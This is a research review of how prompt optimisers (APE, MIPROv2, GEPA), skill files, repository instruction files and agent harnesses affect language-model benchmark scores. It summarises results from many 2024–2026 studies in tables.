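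Better models could make careful prompting more valuable if they can use details that older models ignored. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports evidence for this from an experiment with image generators. According to MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models*, nearly 1,900 people each had 25 minutes to reproduce a target image by writing at least ten prompts, with a bonus for the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned them to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 secretly rewrote their prompts.

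People who used DALL-E 3 produced images closer to the target, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer and more descriptive. To separate the effect of the model from that of the prompts, the researchers ran the old DALL-E 2 prompts on DALL-E 3. Let M₁ and M₂ be the old and new models, and p₁ and p₂ the prompts that people wrote for each. If S is the similarity to the target image, the total improvement is

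S(M₂, p₂) − S(M₁, p₁) = [S(M₂, p₁) − S(M₁, p₁)] + [S(M₂, p₂) − S(M₂, p₁)]

About half of the total improvement came from changing the model while keeping the old prompts, and the other half from adapting the prompts to the new model.

The researchers expect a similar pattern in writing and coding, but they didn't test it. Reproducing a picture depends unusually heavily on the prompt, because the model can't see the picture and the user has to describe it. A longer description supplies missing information, just as including a refund policy does when a model writes a customer email. The experiment therefore gives less support to the search for magic words than to the view that gains will come from context. The result for GPT-4's rewriting also fits this view. MIT Sloan reports that rewriting made performance 58% worse than with DALL-E 3 alone, because GPT-4 often added details or changed what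 the user meant. GPT-4 could improve the style of a description, but it couldn't see the picture the user was describing.

Still, the second bracket is worth measuring for language models, since many people keep their old prompts when they change models. Claude Code provides a rough equivalent. Anthropic adapted the prompt by shortening it and reports no measurable loss on its coding tests, but doesn't say whether scores improved. OpenAI's 10–15% would be a larger effect of the same kind if the longer prompts in its tests were written for earlier models.

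## Letting software search for better prompts

A prompt optimiser is a program that can test hundreds of wordings, compared with the dozen a person may test. If good prompts for newer models remain undiscovered, the optimiser is more likely to find them. It needs some way to score outputs, such as examples with known answers, but it doesn't need access to the model's weights.

### The common loop

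Most optimisers work similarly. In the version used in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), a program runs the current prompt on training examples and collects the wrong answers. It puts the prompt and those failures into a second prompt, the meta-prompt, and sends this to a language model to get revised versions. The program scores each version on separate validation examples, keeps the best and repeats the cycle up to three times. It then scores the winner on held-out test questions.

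The approach goes back to Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in 2022. APE gave a model several inputs with their correct outputs, had it propose instructions that would produce those outputs, and kept the highest-scoring proposals. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, notes that further rounds of search soon stopped helping APE, so its creators turned them off by default. OPRO (2023) also used a language model to search for instructions in ordinary language.

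DSPy, a programming framework, tunes all the prompts in a program that calls a language model several times. Its optimiser MIPROv2 has a model propose instructions, and collects worked examples that the model solved correctly. It then looks for the best combination of instructions and examples, using the scores so far to decide what to try next (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*). Other optimisers, according to *p1* (2026), revise prompts using written criticism, or use reinforcement learning to train a model that writes prompts.

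### How GEPA works

A score of 0 shows that a prompt failed, but not why. GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also uses the text that a system produces as it works. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that call a language model several times, with a different prompt for each kind of call. A candidate is a full set of these prompts, and a rollout is one run of the system on one example, including the scoring. The program follows these steps:

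1. Divide the training data into a feedback set, for finding faults, and a selection set, for comparing candidates. Score the starting prompts on every example in the selection set.
2. For each selection example, list the candidates with the highest score. Drop any candidate that another one beats on some examples and matches on the rest. Pick one of the remaining candidates at random, favouring those that lead on more examples.
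3. Choose one of that candidate's prompts to revise, taking them in turn.
4. Run the candidate on three examples from the feedback set. Record the trace (the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs), the score and any written feedback, such as an error message.
5. Give a language model the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and ask it to write a better instruction.
6. Run the revised candidate on the same three examples. If its average score has risen, add it to the pool and score it on the whole selection set. Otherwise, discard it.
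7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the budget of rollouts runs out, then return the candidate with the best average on the selection set.

The candidates that survive step 2 form the Pareto set. Suppose prompt A solves the first three of four examples, B solves only the first two, and C solves only the fourth. A makes B redundant, so the program drops B and picks A three times in four and C one time in four. A search that always revised the best prompt would never return to C, the only one that solves the fourth example. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, choosing from the Pareto set raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with about 6 for always revising the best prompt.

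HotpotQA, one of Agrawal and colleagues' tasks, illustrates a round. Its questions need facts from several Wikipedia articles, so the system searches once, summarises what it found and writes a second search query. The starting prompt for that query was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." Suppose a question asks for the population of a whole archipelago, and the first search found only an article about one small parish in it. The prompt doesn't include the purpose of the second query, so the model rewords the question, and the search returns the same article. The scoring program reports that the article on the archipelago is still missing.

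A language model reads the trace and this message and writes a new prompt. Under the new prompt, the query should look for documents that the first search missed, not paraphrase the question. If the summary covers a small place but the question concerns a wider region, the query should name the region. If the average score on the three examples rises, the new prompt joins the pool. This round is invented, but the starting prompt is real, and the new instructions come from the much longer prompt that GEPA eventually produced.

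*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) extends the idea from instructions to the wider context. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes the method as a cycle of generation, reflection and curation. A system attempts tasks, draws lessons from the attempts and decides what to keep in the context. The later paper lets software revise this procedure too, and reports higher training accuracy with 4.8 times fewer rollouts. Its contexts range from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens.

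### GEPA against MIPROv2 and reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks with two models, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. In HoVer, the model finds evidence for claims. In PUPA, it uses an outside model without revealing private details. IFBench tests whether it obeys precise constraints, and the other two new tasks test mathematics. The researchers also used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, to train a small set of weights added to Qwen3 8B. The scores are percentages on test questions.

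| Task | Qwen3 8B, starting prompt | Qwen3 8B, MIPROv2 | Qwen3 8B, GRPO | Qwen3 8B, GEPA | GPT-4.1 mini, starting prompt | GPT-4.1 mini, MIPROv2 | GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 55.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 47.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 81.6 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 36.2 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
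| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 20.0 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 rollouts per task, MIPROv2 about as many, and GRPO 24,000. The GEPA searches on GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. The results include one score for each combination of method, model and task, and don't show how much it would vary if the search were repeated.

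GEPA's 6-point lead over GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, comes almost entirely from HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks that involve searching for documents. On AIME, GRPO was 6 points ahead. GRPO added only one point on HotpotQA, where better prompts added 20, so that training run may have been weak. GEPA also had more information, because its feedback listed the missing documents, while GRPO received only a score. The comparison shows that written feedback can make learning much more efficient, but it doesn't show that prompts can achieve more than changes to the weights.

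*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes how efficiently a method searches from what it could achieve in principle. It cites a simpler prompt search that did well against GRPO overall, though GRPO did better on some tasks. *P^2O* (2026) and *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) combine the two approaches by running GEPA alongside reinforcement learning.

### How much a simple search achieves

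Chen reran GEPA and MIPROv2 on the same six tasks and two models, and compared them with a simpler search much like APE. The simpler search gives a model some random examples, has it write a prompt, scores that prompt on validation questions, and keeps it if it beats the best so far. It doesn't use traces or revise earlier prompts.

GEPA still gained 10.9 points on GPT-4.1 mini and 11.4 on Qwen3 8B. But the simple search matched GEPA's average on GPT-4.1 mini (61.1%) and was only 0.4 points lower on Qwen3 8B, with fewer than half as many rollouts. On GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA led by 6.0 points on HotpotQA and 4.7 on LiveBench-Math, the simple search led on three tasks, and the two tied on AIME. Reading traces may therefore help most when a system has several steps that can go wrong.

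The tie is less exact than it looks, because each figure comes from a single selected run and Chen gave the simple search more than ten times as many rollouts on HoVer after its first attempt scored poorly. With the first attempt's score, the simple search would have averaged 59.6% on GPT-4.1 mini.

With its starting prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3% on AIME in Agrawal and colleagues' tests but 47.3% in Chen's. That 20-point gap is larger than any optimiser's gain on AIME in either study, so something other than the optimised prompt, perhaps the space allowed for reasoning, affected the scores more.

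*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) gives further evidence that much of the benefit comes from trying many prompts. In one experiment, using validation questions to choose among five revisions at each step did significantly better than accepting every revision, but testing a single revision and rejecting it if it scored worse did not do significantly better.

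### Results on newer models

Lesort and colleagues tested six optimisers on eight models with chess puzzles, which leave plenty of room for improvement. They used 559 puzzles for training and another 559 for testing, and ran each combination of model and optimiser three times. Each model received the position as text, along with a list of legal moves. The starting prompt asked only for the best move.

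| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Significant gain from any optimiser | Tokens written per move with starting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% | No | 8,227 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | None improved it | No | 1,529 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% | Yes | 14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% | Yes | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% | No | 12 |
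| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% | Yes | 15 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% | Yes | None; it selects a move |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 5.9% | No | 12 |

The two models that wrote long answers didn't improve significantly, even though they failed two-thirds of the puzzles and so had room to improve. One optimiser, which adds examples of puzzles that the model has already solved, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score to 23.2%. The lack of improvement is what one would expect if reasoning models need prompting techniques less. However, this is only two models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini didn't improve either, though they wrote very short answers.

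Most of these are cheaper models, and the researchers set reasoning to low where they could, so the results may not apply to the strongest models. Changing the model also helped more than changing the prompt. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is larger than the Lite version, solved 55.4% with the starting prompt and more reasoning. When three of the improved models played against a chess program, their best prompts brought no significant improvement.

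In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) tested four kinds of optimiser, including GEPA, on the reasoning model Qwen3.8-flash and found no significant gain. The model already solved all 60 problems from two years of AIME, so that test couldn't show a gain. It scored about 87% on GPQA Diamond, where GEPA ran for 28 rounds without finding a revision worth keeping.

On a model labelled gpt-6, by contrast, GEPA raised the score on a financial analysis task from 0.70 to 0.84 out of 1. This is the best evidence of a gain on a very recent model, but it is weak. The usual test set had only 20 examples, and the paper also gives the final score as 0.89, which doesn't match its stated gain. The service that supplied gpt-6 sometimes substituted another model, though Yang and Li excluded results whose source they couldn't verify.

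### Whether the gains last on new questions

In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, optimised prompts kept about two-thirds of their gain on new questions. Of the 12 searches that improved the validation score, nine also improved the test score, and the other three each lowered it by one question.

Gains can also carry over to new topics. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes a search that used 24 validation tasks to tune two prompts for a research agent. On 500 test tasks about entirely different topics, the average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks.

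Other searches lowered test accuracy. In *MAGE* (2026), the prompts GEPA found using 30 training examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. When Chen tripled the number of rollouts on LiveBench-Math, validation accuracy rose but test accuracy fell.

A large gap between validation and test scores can come from a harder test as well as from overfitting. On IFBench, Chen's prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% in validation and 51.5% in the test. By design, the test includes kinds of constraint that the training and validation data lack. The starting prompt scored only 48.1% on it, so most of the gap probably comes from the harder test.

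### Moving an optimised prompt to another model

A prompt that explains what a task requires should help many models, but one fitted to a single model's habits may not.

Agrawal and colleagues' prompts for Qwen3 8B transferred well to GPT-4.1 mini, raising its average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts tuned on GPT-4.1 mini itself. Lesort and colleagues had mixed results when they took chess prompts tuned for one model and tried them on others. Accuracy rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 helped all seven other models, and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to 17.6%, more than any optimiser achieved on that model directly. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain of any prompt on the model it was tuned for, but made five of the other seven models worse.

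Other studies also found uneven transfer:

- *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) exchanged system prompts among 11 models on a language inference test, and accuracy fell by 1.4% on average.
- In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned on DeepSeek-V3 usually helped Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1 less, and a few did worse than the starting prompt.
- *Beyond the Answer* (2026) tried optimised prompts on other models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did better on both tests with a hand-written request for a chain of thought.

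Few studies have tested whether prompts tuned on one model work on its direct successor. *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) did so with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, both now obsolete. Prompts tuned on GPT-3.5 Turbo beat the default prompts on GPT-4o by 1.3% to 3.3%. Optimising them again on GPT-4o often eroded this gain, because early revisions overwrote useful instructions.

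*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested newer models that also read images. Prompts tuned on three older models, including Qwen2.5-VL, scored between 71.5% and 73.1% on Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 75.0% for a prompt tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself by the same method. A prompt tuned on one model can also help a stronger one. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), a prompt tuned for a Flash model raised the larger Pro model's score from 72.5% to 80% on a single puzzle task, though Flash itself reached 91% with the same prompt.

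### Stating the requirements or improving the ability

An optimiser can raise a score by finding the form of answer that the marking program accepts. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports that the optimiser GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 500 problems from the MATH test from 85.2% to 90.8%. The new prompt asked for exact values instead of decimals and specified how to write multiple-choice answers, so answers that had been nearly right were marked correct. The model may not have become any better at mathematics. A prompt that a person improved by hand raised the score by 2.0 points, which wasn't statistically significant, so the search still found requirements that the person had missed.

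Yang and Li measured this effect in their gpt-6 experiment. One section of GEPA's prompt reproduced part of the marking scheme, which the optimiser had worked out from feedback on failures. Removing that section lowered the score from 0.844 to 0.809, so it accounted for about a quarter of the gain. Yang and Li attribute the rest to better instructions, such as those on the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. Some of these instructions may also have been requirements that the starting prompt left out.

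Optimisers can also add facts to a prompt. GEPA's meta-prompt instructs the model to collect specialised information about the task and include it in the new instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote programs for an AMD chip, and the feedback could include relevant parts of the technical manual. A single optimised prompt raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.3% to 26.9%. Much of the knowledge behind this gain may have come from the manual.

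Formatting errors can also push a prompt's score far below the model's ability. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal to search for instructions that lowered GPT-5 mini's score on AIME 2025 without contradicting the task. A prompt with irrelevant facts about honey, the Nile and dolphins reduced the score from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number, so the low score is little evidence of how well the model could solve the problems.

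AIME offers better evidence that optimisation can bring out ability, because its answers are whole numbers and there is little to learn about how to format them. GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's score by 10 points in the original study and 8 in Chen's. That is only two or three problems out of 30, but Qwen3 8B also improved in both studies. Neither study compared GEPA's prompts with one carefully written by a person, so they don't show that the search found anything a careful person would have missed. A fairer test would start from a prompt that states every requirement, and would accept equivalent answers in any form.

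Prompt search cannot fix some failures. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes a search for prompts that make a model check whether evidence supports a claim. The same 49 of 120 test cases came out wrong with every prompt tried, including the starting one. In 40 of those 49, the model rejected a claim that the evidence supported. The search slightly changed how readily the model accepted claims, but did not enable it to verify the difficult ones.

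## Instruction files, skills and agent harnesses

A prompt optimiser usually revises instructions that stay the same across questions, but an agent's context changes at every step. File contents, tool results and the model's earlier output may soon outweigh what the prompt writer wrote. If gains are moving from wording to context, choosing this material well should raise scores more than better phrasing does.

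### How an agent's context is put together

Suppose a user asks a programming agent to fix a bug in the discount codes of an online shop. Before the model writes its first token, the harness typically assembles these parts:

- The system prompt.
- Descriptions of the tools the model can call, such as file search and a command line.
- An instruction file from the repository, the folder that holds the project's code. Developers usually name it AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md and use it to explain how to build, test and format the code.
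- The names and short descriptions of any installed skills. A skill is a folder of guidance for one kind of task, with instructions in a file called SKILL.md and sometimes scripts or templates.
- Notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions, if it has a memory.
- The user's request.

The model might respond by calling for a search of the code for "discount". The harness runs the search, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. If one of the skills covers rounding currency amounts, the model can open its SKILL.md, and the full text enters the context only then. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed public skills in *SkillsBench* and found that the median SKILL.md has about 1,200 tokens. A hundred skills of that length would take up about 120,000 tokens if the harness loaded them all at the start.

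A long task eventually fills the context window. The harness can then have the model summarise its work and continue from the summary, which developers call compaction. Anthropic says that in Claude Code the summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops old tool output, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. An agent can also save notes in a file, or pass a search to a sub-agent with a separate context. The sub-agent may read tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand.

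Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, treat the harness as something that can itself be optimised. If sₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, the harness h computes the context

xₜ = h(sₜ)

and the model draws its next output from p(y | xₜ). Someone who writes an instruction file fixes one part of xₜ, while someone who changes the harness changes the function h.

Anthropic's engineers compare the limits on a long context to an "attention budget" that each added token partly uses up. They attribute the limit partly to training data, which contains more short texts than long ones and so gives models less practice with connections across a long context. They advise finding the smallest set of useful tokens, but give no figures for how fast accuracy declines as the context grows.

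Lee and colleagues found that a longer context can bring little benefit. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, three classification tasks, such as predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. The model averaged 27.4% with no examples and 40.8% with all the available examples, which took up about 12,300 tokens. With Agentic Context Engineering, the method that collects lessons from earlier attempts, it scored 40.9% using 50,800 tokens. With a harness found by automated search, it scored 48.6% using 11,400 tokens. The contexts also differed in content, so these results don't isolate the effect of length.

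### Skills chosen by people and skills written by models

Li and colleagues tested skills on 87 tasks in eight fields, including science, finance and cybersecurity. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times without skills and three times with skills that people had selected for that task. The skills had to contain expertise for a class of problems, not the solution to the specific task. With skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved.

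In a further test on three of the combinations, the model wrote its own skills before attempting each task. The table compares these three with some others.

| Model | Harness | No skills | Selected skills | Change with selected skills | Change with the model's own skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | +15.8 | Not tested |
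| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | +11.1 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | +24.8 | −11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | +19.0 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | +4.1 | Not tested |

Without skills, Claude Opus 4.7 did about equally well in both harnesses, but with skills it scored 8 points higher in Claude Code than in the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar pattern. The harness seems to have mainly affected how well these models used the skills.

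Skills also helped strong models. They removed 33% of failures for GPT-5.5 in OpenHands, which scored highest without skills, but only 5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which scored lowest.

Large amounts of guidance helped less than moderate amounts. Tasks with two or three skills gained 19.0 points, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Skills of standard length added 21.5 points, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. On 13 of the 87 tasks, skills lowered the pass rate, for instance by prescribing an unnecessarily complicated procedure when the model would otherwise have used a simpler one.

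The average gain probably overstates what skills do for a typical task. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which the results with and without skills didn't measurably differ, so their benchmark leaves out many of the cases where skills make no difference. Some of the most useful skills also described the file format that the checking program required, much as prompt optimisers have found marking rules. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a design for a new test, also points out that the evidence for skills comes almost entirely from hand-picked ones, whereas an agent in ordinary use has to choose from whatever its user has installed. Li and colleagues' benchmark has also changed, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions aren't directly comparable.

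### Instruction files in code repositories

More than 60,000 public repositories contain an instruction file for agents, but tests have found little benefit from these files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 300 programming tasks from SWE-bench, which takes real problems from popular repositories without instruction files, and 138 from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such files. The agents worked with no file, with a file that their own model wrote using the vendor's recommended command, and, in the second set, with the developers' file.

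| Model | SWE-bench, no file | SWE-bench, model's file | Less popular repositories, no file | Less popular repositories, model's file | Less popular repositories, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 47.7% | 47.6% | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Coder | 31.1% | 32.4% | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
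| Average | 48.8% | 48.3% | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither the developers' instruction files nor the models' own made a significant difference compared with no file, though the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. Each score on the smaller set has a standard error of about 4 points, so a small benefit is still possible. The models' files also raised the cost of a task by 20–23%, because agents ran more tests and read more files.

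Agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a Python tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. An instruction file can therefore make an agent follow a team's conventions, which is useful to the team even if the agent solves no more tasks.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without guidance and 55.6% with the repository's context file in every request. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the figures were 58.8% and 56.9%. With only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, the study would have missed even a 30-point effect more than 40% of the time. Its analysis of failures is more informative. In one near miss, the agent was supposed to refresh a login token before it expired, but it wrote code that tried again after a failure. No fact about the repository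 would have corrected that poor design choice.

In one repository, the instruction file did help Claude work faster by warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the warning in its context, Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri noticed this only after the main analysis, and the data covered just five tasks.

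### Why skills helped more than repository files

The results most likely differ because the skills contained information the models lacked, while the repository files mostly repeated what an agent could find by reading the project. When Gloaguen and colleagues checked this by deleting all other documentation from the repositories, the model-written instruction files raised success rates by 2.7 points on average. The differences between fields in SkillsBench also fit this explanation. Skills added 28.8 points in natural science, where the tasks depended on specialised procedures, but 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics, which training data cover better.

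The choice of tasks adds to the contrast. SkillsBench selected tasks partly because skills affected them, and each skill suited its task. A repository file goes into the context for every task in the project, so much of it is irrelevant to any one task.

Model-written guidance did poorly in both studies. A model that writes instructions before it has tried the task has no new information to put in them. Li and colleagues also found that agents sometimes never opened the skills they had written, that writing them took effort away from the task, and that some of the skills contained errors stated with confidence. Prompt optimisers have done better with model-written instructions because they test each version and report the failures back to the model.

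### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying actions. The score compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people needed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, used a simple harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that this harness had lowered its models' scores. After every action, the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning and kept only a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every step, and it gradually lost track of what it had tried. When OpenAI's researchers kept the reasoning and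 compacted the older history instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later measured a similar effect itself. In September 2026, it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on games that it doesn't publish. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. Neither harness gives the model extra information about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these scores for each setting of reasoning effort:

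| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

The best-known figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings, but the gap is about as large when both harnesses run at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run also cost less with the Provider Adapter, at $17,332 instead of $26,098. With the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. This may be because, without hidden reasoning, it put more of its reasoning into the visible notes, which the harness kept.

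ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the fair comparison between companies, and argues that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter result is closer to what the model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score was 62.7%.

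### Harnesses that make little difference

Replacing one competent harness with another usually changes much less. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two products with METR's own general-purpose harnesses. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. One of METR's harnesses, ReAct, is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In the other, Triframe, one run of the model gives advice, several propose actions and others rate the proposals, and then the highest-rated action is carried out.

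METR repeated each comparison on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of them, effectively a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%, so Codex looked slightly worse, but the difference was not significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens to work with barely changed its result.

Claude Code and Codex are designed for work alongside a person, which may explain why their more elaborate prompts brought no advantage when the models worked alone. In Codex, GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more, although no user was present. Both models date from 2025. METR suggests that small changes to its versions of the two products could have moderately improved their results.

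Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, made a broader comparison with newer models. They gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails, listings and bookings. They used five harnesses and three levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 53,100 attempts. Average pass rates ranged from 18.8% to 62.5% across models, but only from 42.9% to 45.2% across harnesses. Individual models varied more:

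| Model | OpenClaw | Pi | Hermes | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.4% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 60.0% | 61.0% | 65.3% | 60.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 63.0% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60.0% | 54.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% | 54.1% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 48.7% | 56.0% | 44.6% | 49.4% | 38.1% |

Some of these differences may be in the form of the answer. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right venue, but 331 failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way eight times out of nine in Codex and once out of nine in OpenClaw. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which ranked first, but its average score was only 0.01 points above the runner-up's.

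### How much comes from the model and how much from the harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026) sets out a way to divide the variation in scores. The score of model m in harness h on run σ is

y = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

where μ is the overall average, αₘ is how far the model's average lies from it, and βₕ is the same for the harness. The term γₘₕ captures how well the particular model and harness suit each other, and ε is random variation between runs. Squaring each kind of deviation and adding up the squares gives its share of the total.

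This calculation can also be done from Koc and colleagues' averages, except that the share for the pairing then includes random variation. Across the 11 models that ran in all five harnesses, the model accounts for about 96% of the variation, the harness for 0.4% and the pairing for 4%. Among the four best models alone, in the same harnesses, the model accounts for only 15%, the harness for 47% and the pairing for the rest, because these models are so close in ability that they add little variation. The harness's share therefore depends heavily on which models a study includes. The harness matters to someone choosing among the leading models, but hardly at all to someone choosing between a leading model and a weak one.

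How much the harness matters also depends on which harnesses are compared. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) adjusts for benchmark difficulty and finds that the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues the opposite, citing a leaderboard on which changing the harness moved a single model's score by up to nearly 48 points. The two findings are compatible because the first compares effects across many systems, while the second is the largest swing on record. A harness can greatly lower a model's score by leaving out something the task requires, such as a memory of earlier reasoning in a game the model has to learn. When every harness supplies the essentials, as those in METR's test did, there is less to gain from switching to a better one.

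### Searching over harness code

Lee and colleagues built Meta-Harness, which automatically searches for better versions of the whole harness. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, reads a folder with the code, scores and complete traces of every harness tried so far. It works out why some of them failed and writes new ones. The system tests these, saves the results in the same folder and repeats. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses. Prompt optimisers such as GEPA work from much less material. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA uses about 8,000 tokens for each revision, while one test of a harness can produce up to 10 million.

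Access to the complete traces improved the agent's designs. When it could see only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, its best design reached 41.3% on the classification tasks. Adding written summaries did not help (the best score was 38.7%), but access to the traces raised the best score to 56.7%.

On held-out test questions, the chosen harness scored 48.6%, 7.7 points above Agentic Context Engineering, but the gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 29% to 45% on criminal charges and from 77.8% to 86.8% on diagnosing diseases from symptoms, and fell from 16% to 14% on a chemistry task. In another experiment, the benefit of one harness that looks up relevant material carried over to five models not used in the search, raising their scores on 200 olympiad-level mathematics problems by an average of 4.7 points.

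### Which of these gains come from prompting in the narrow sense

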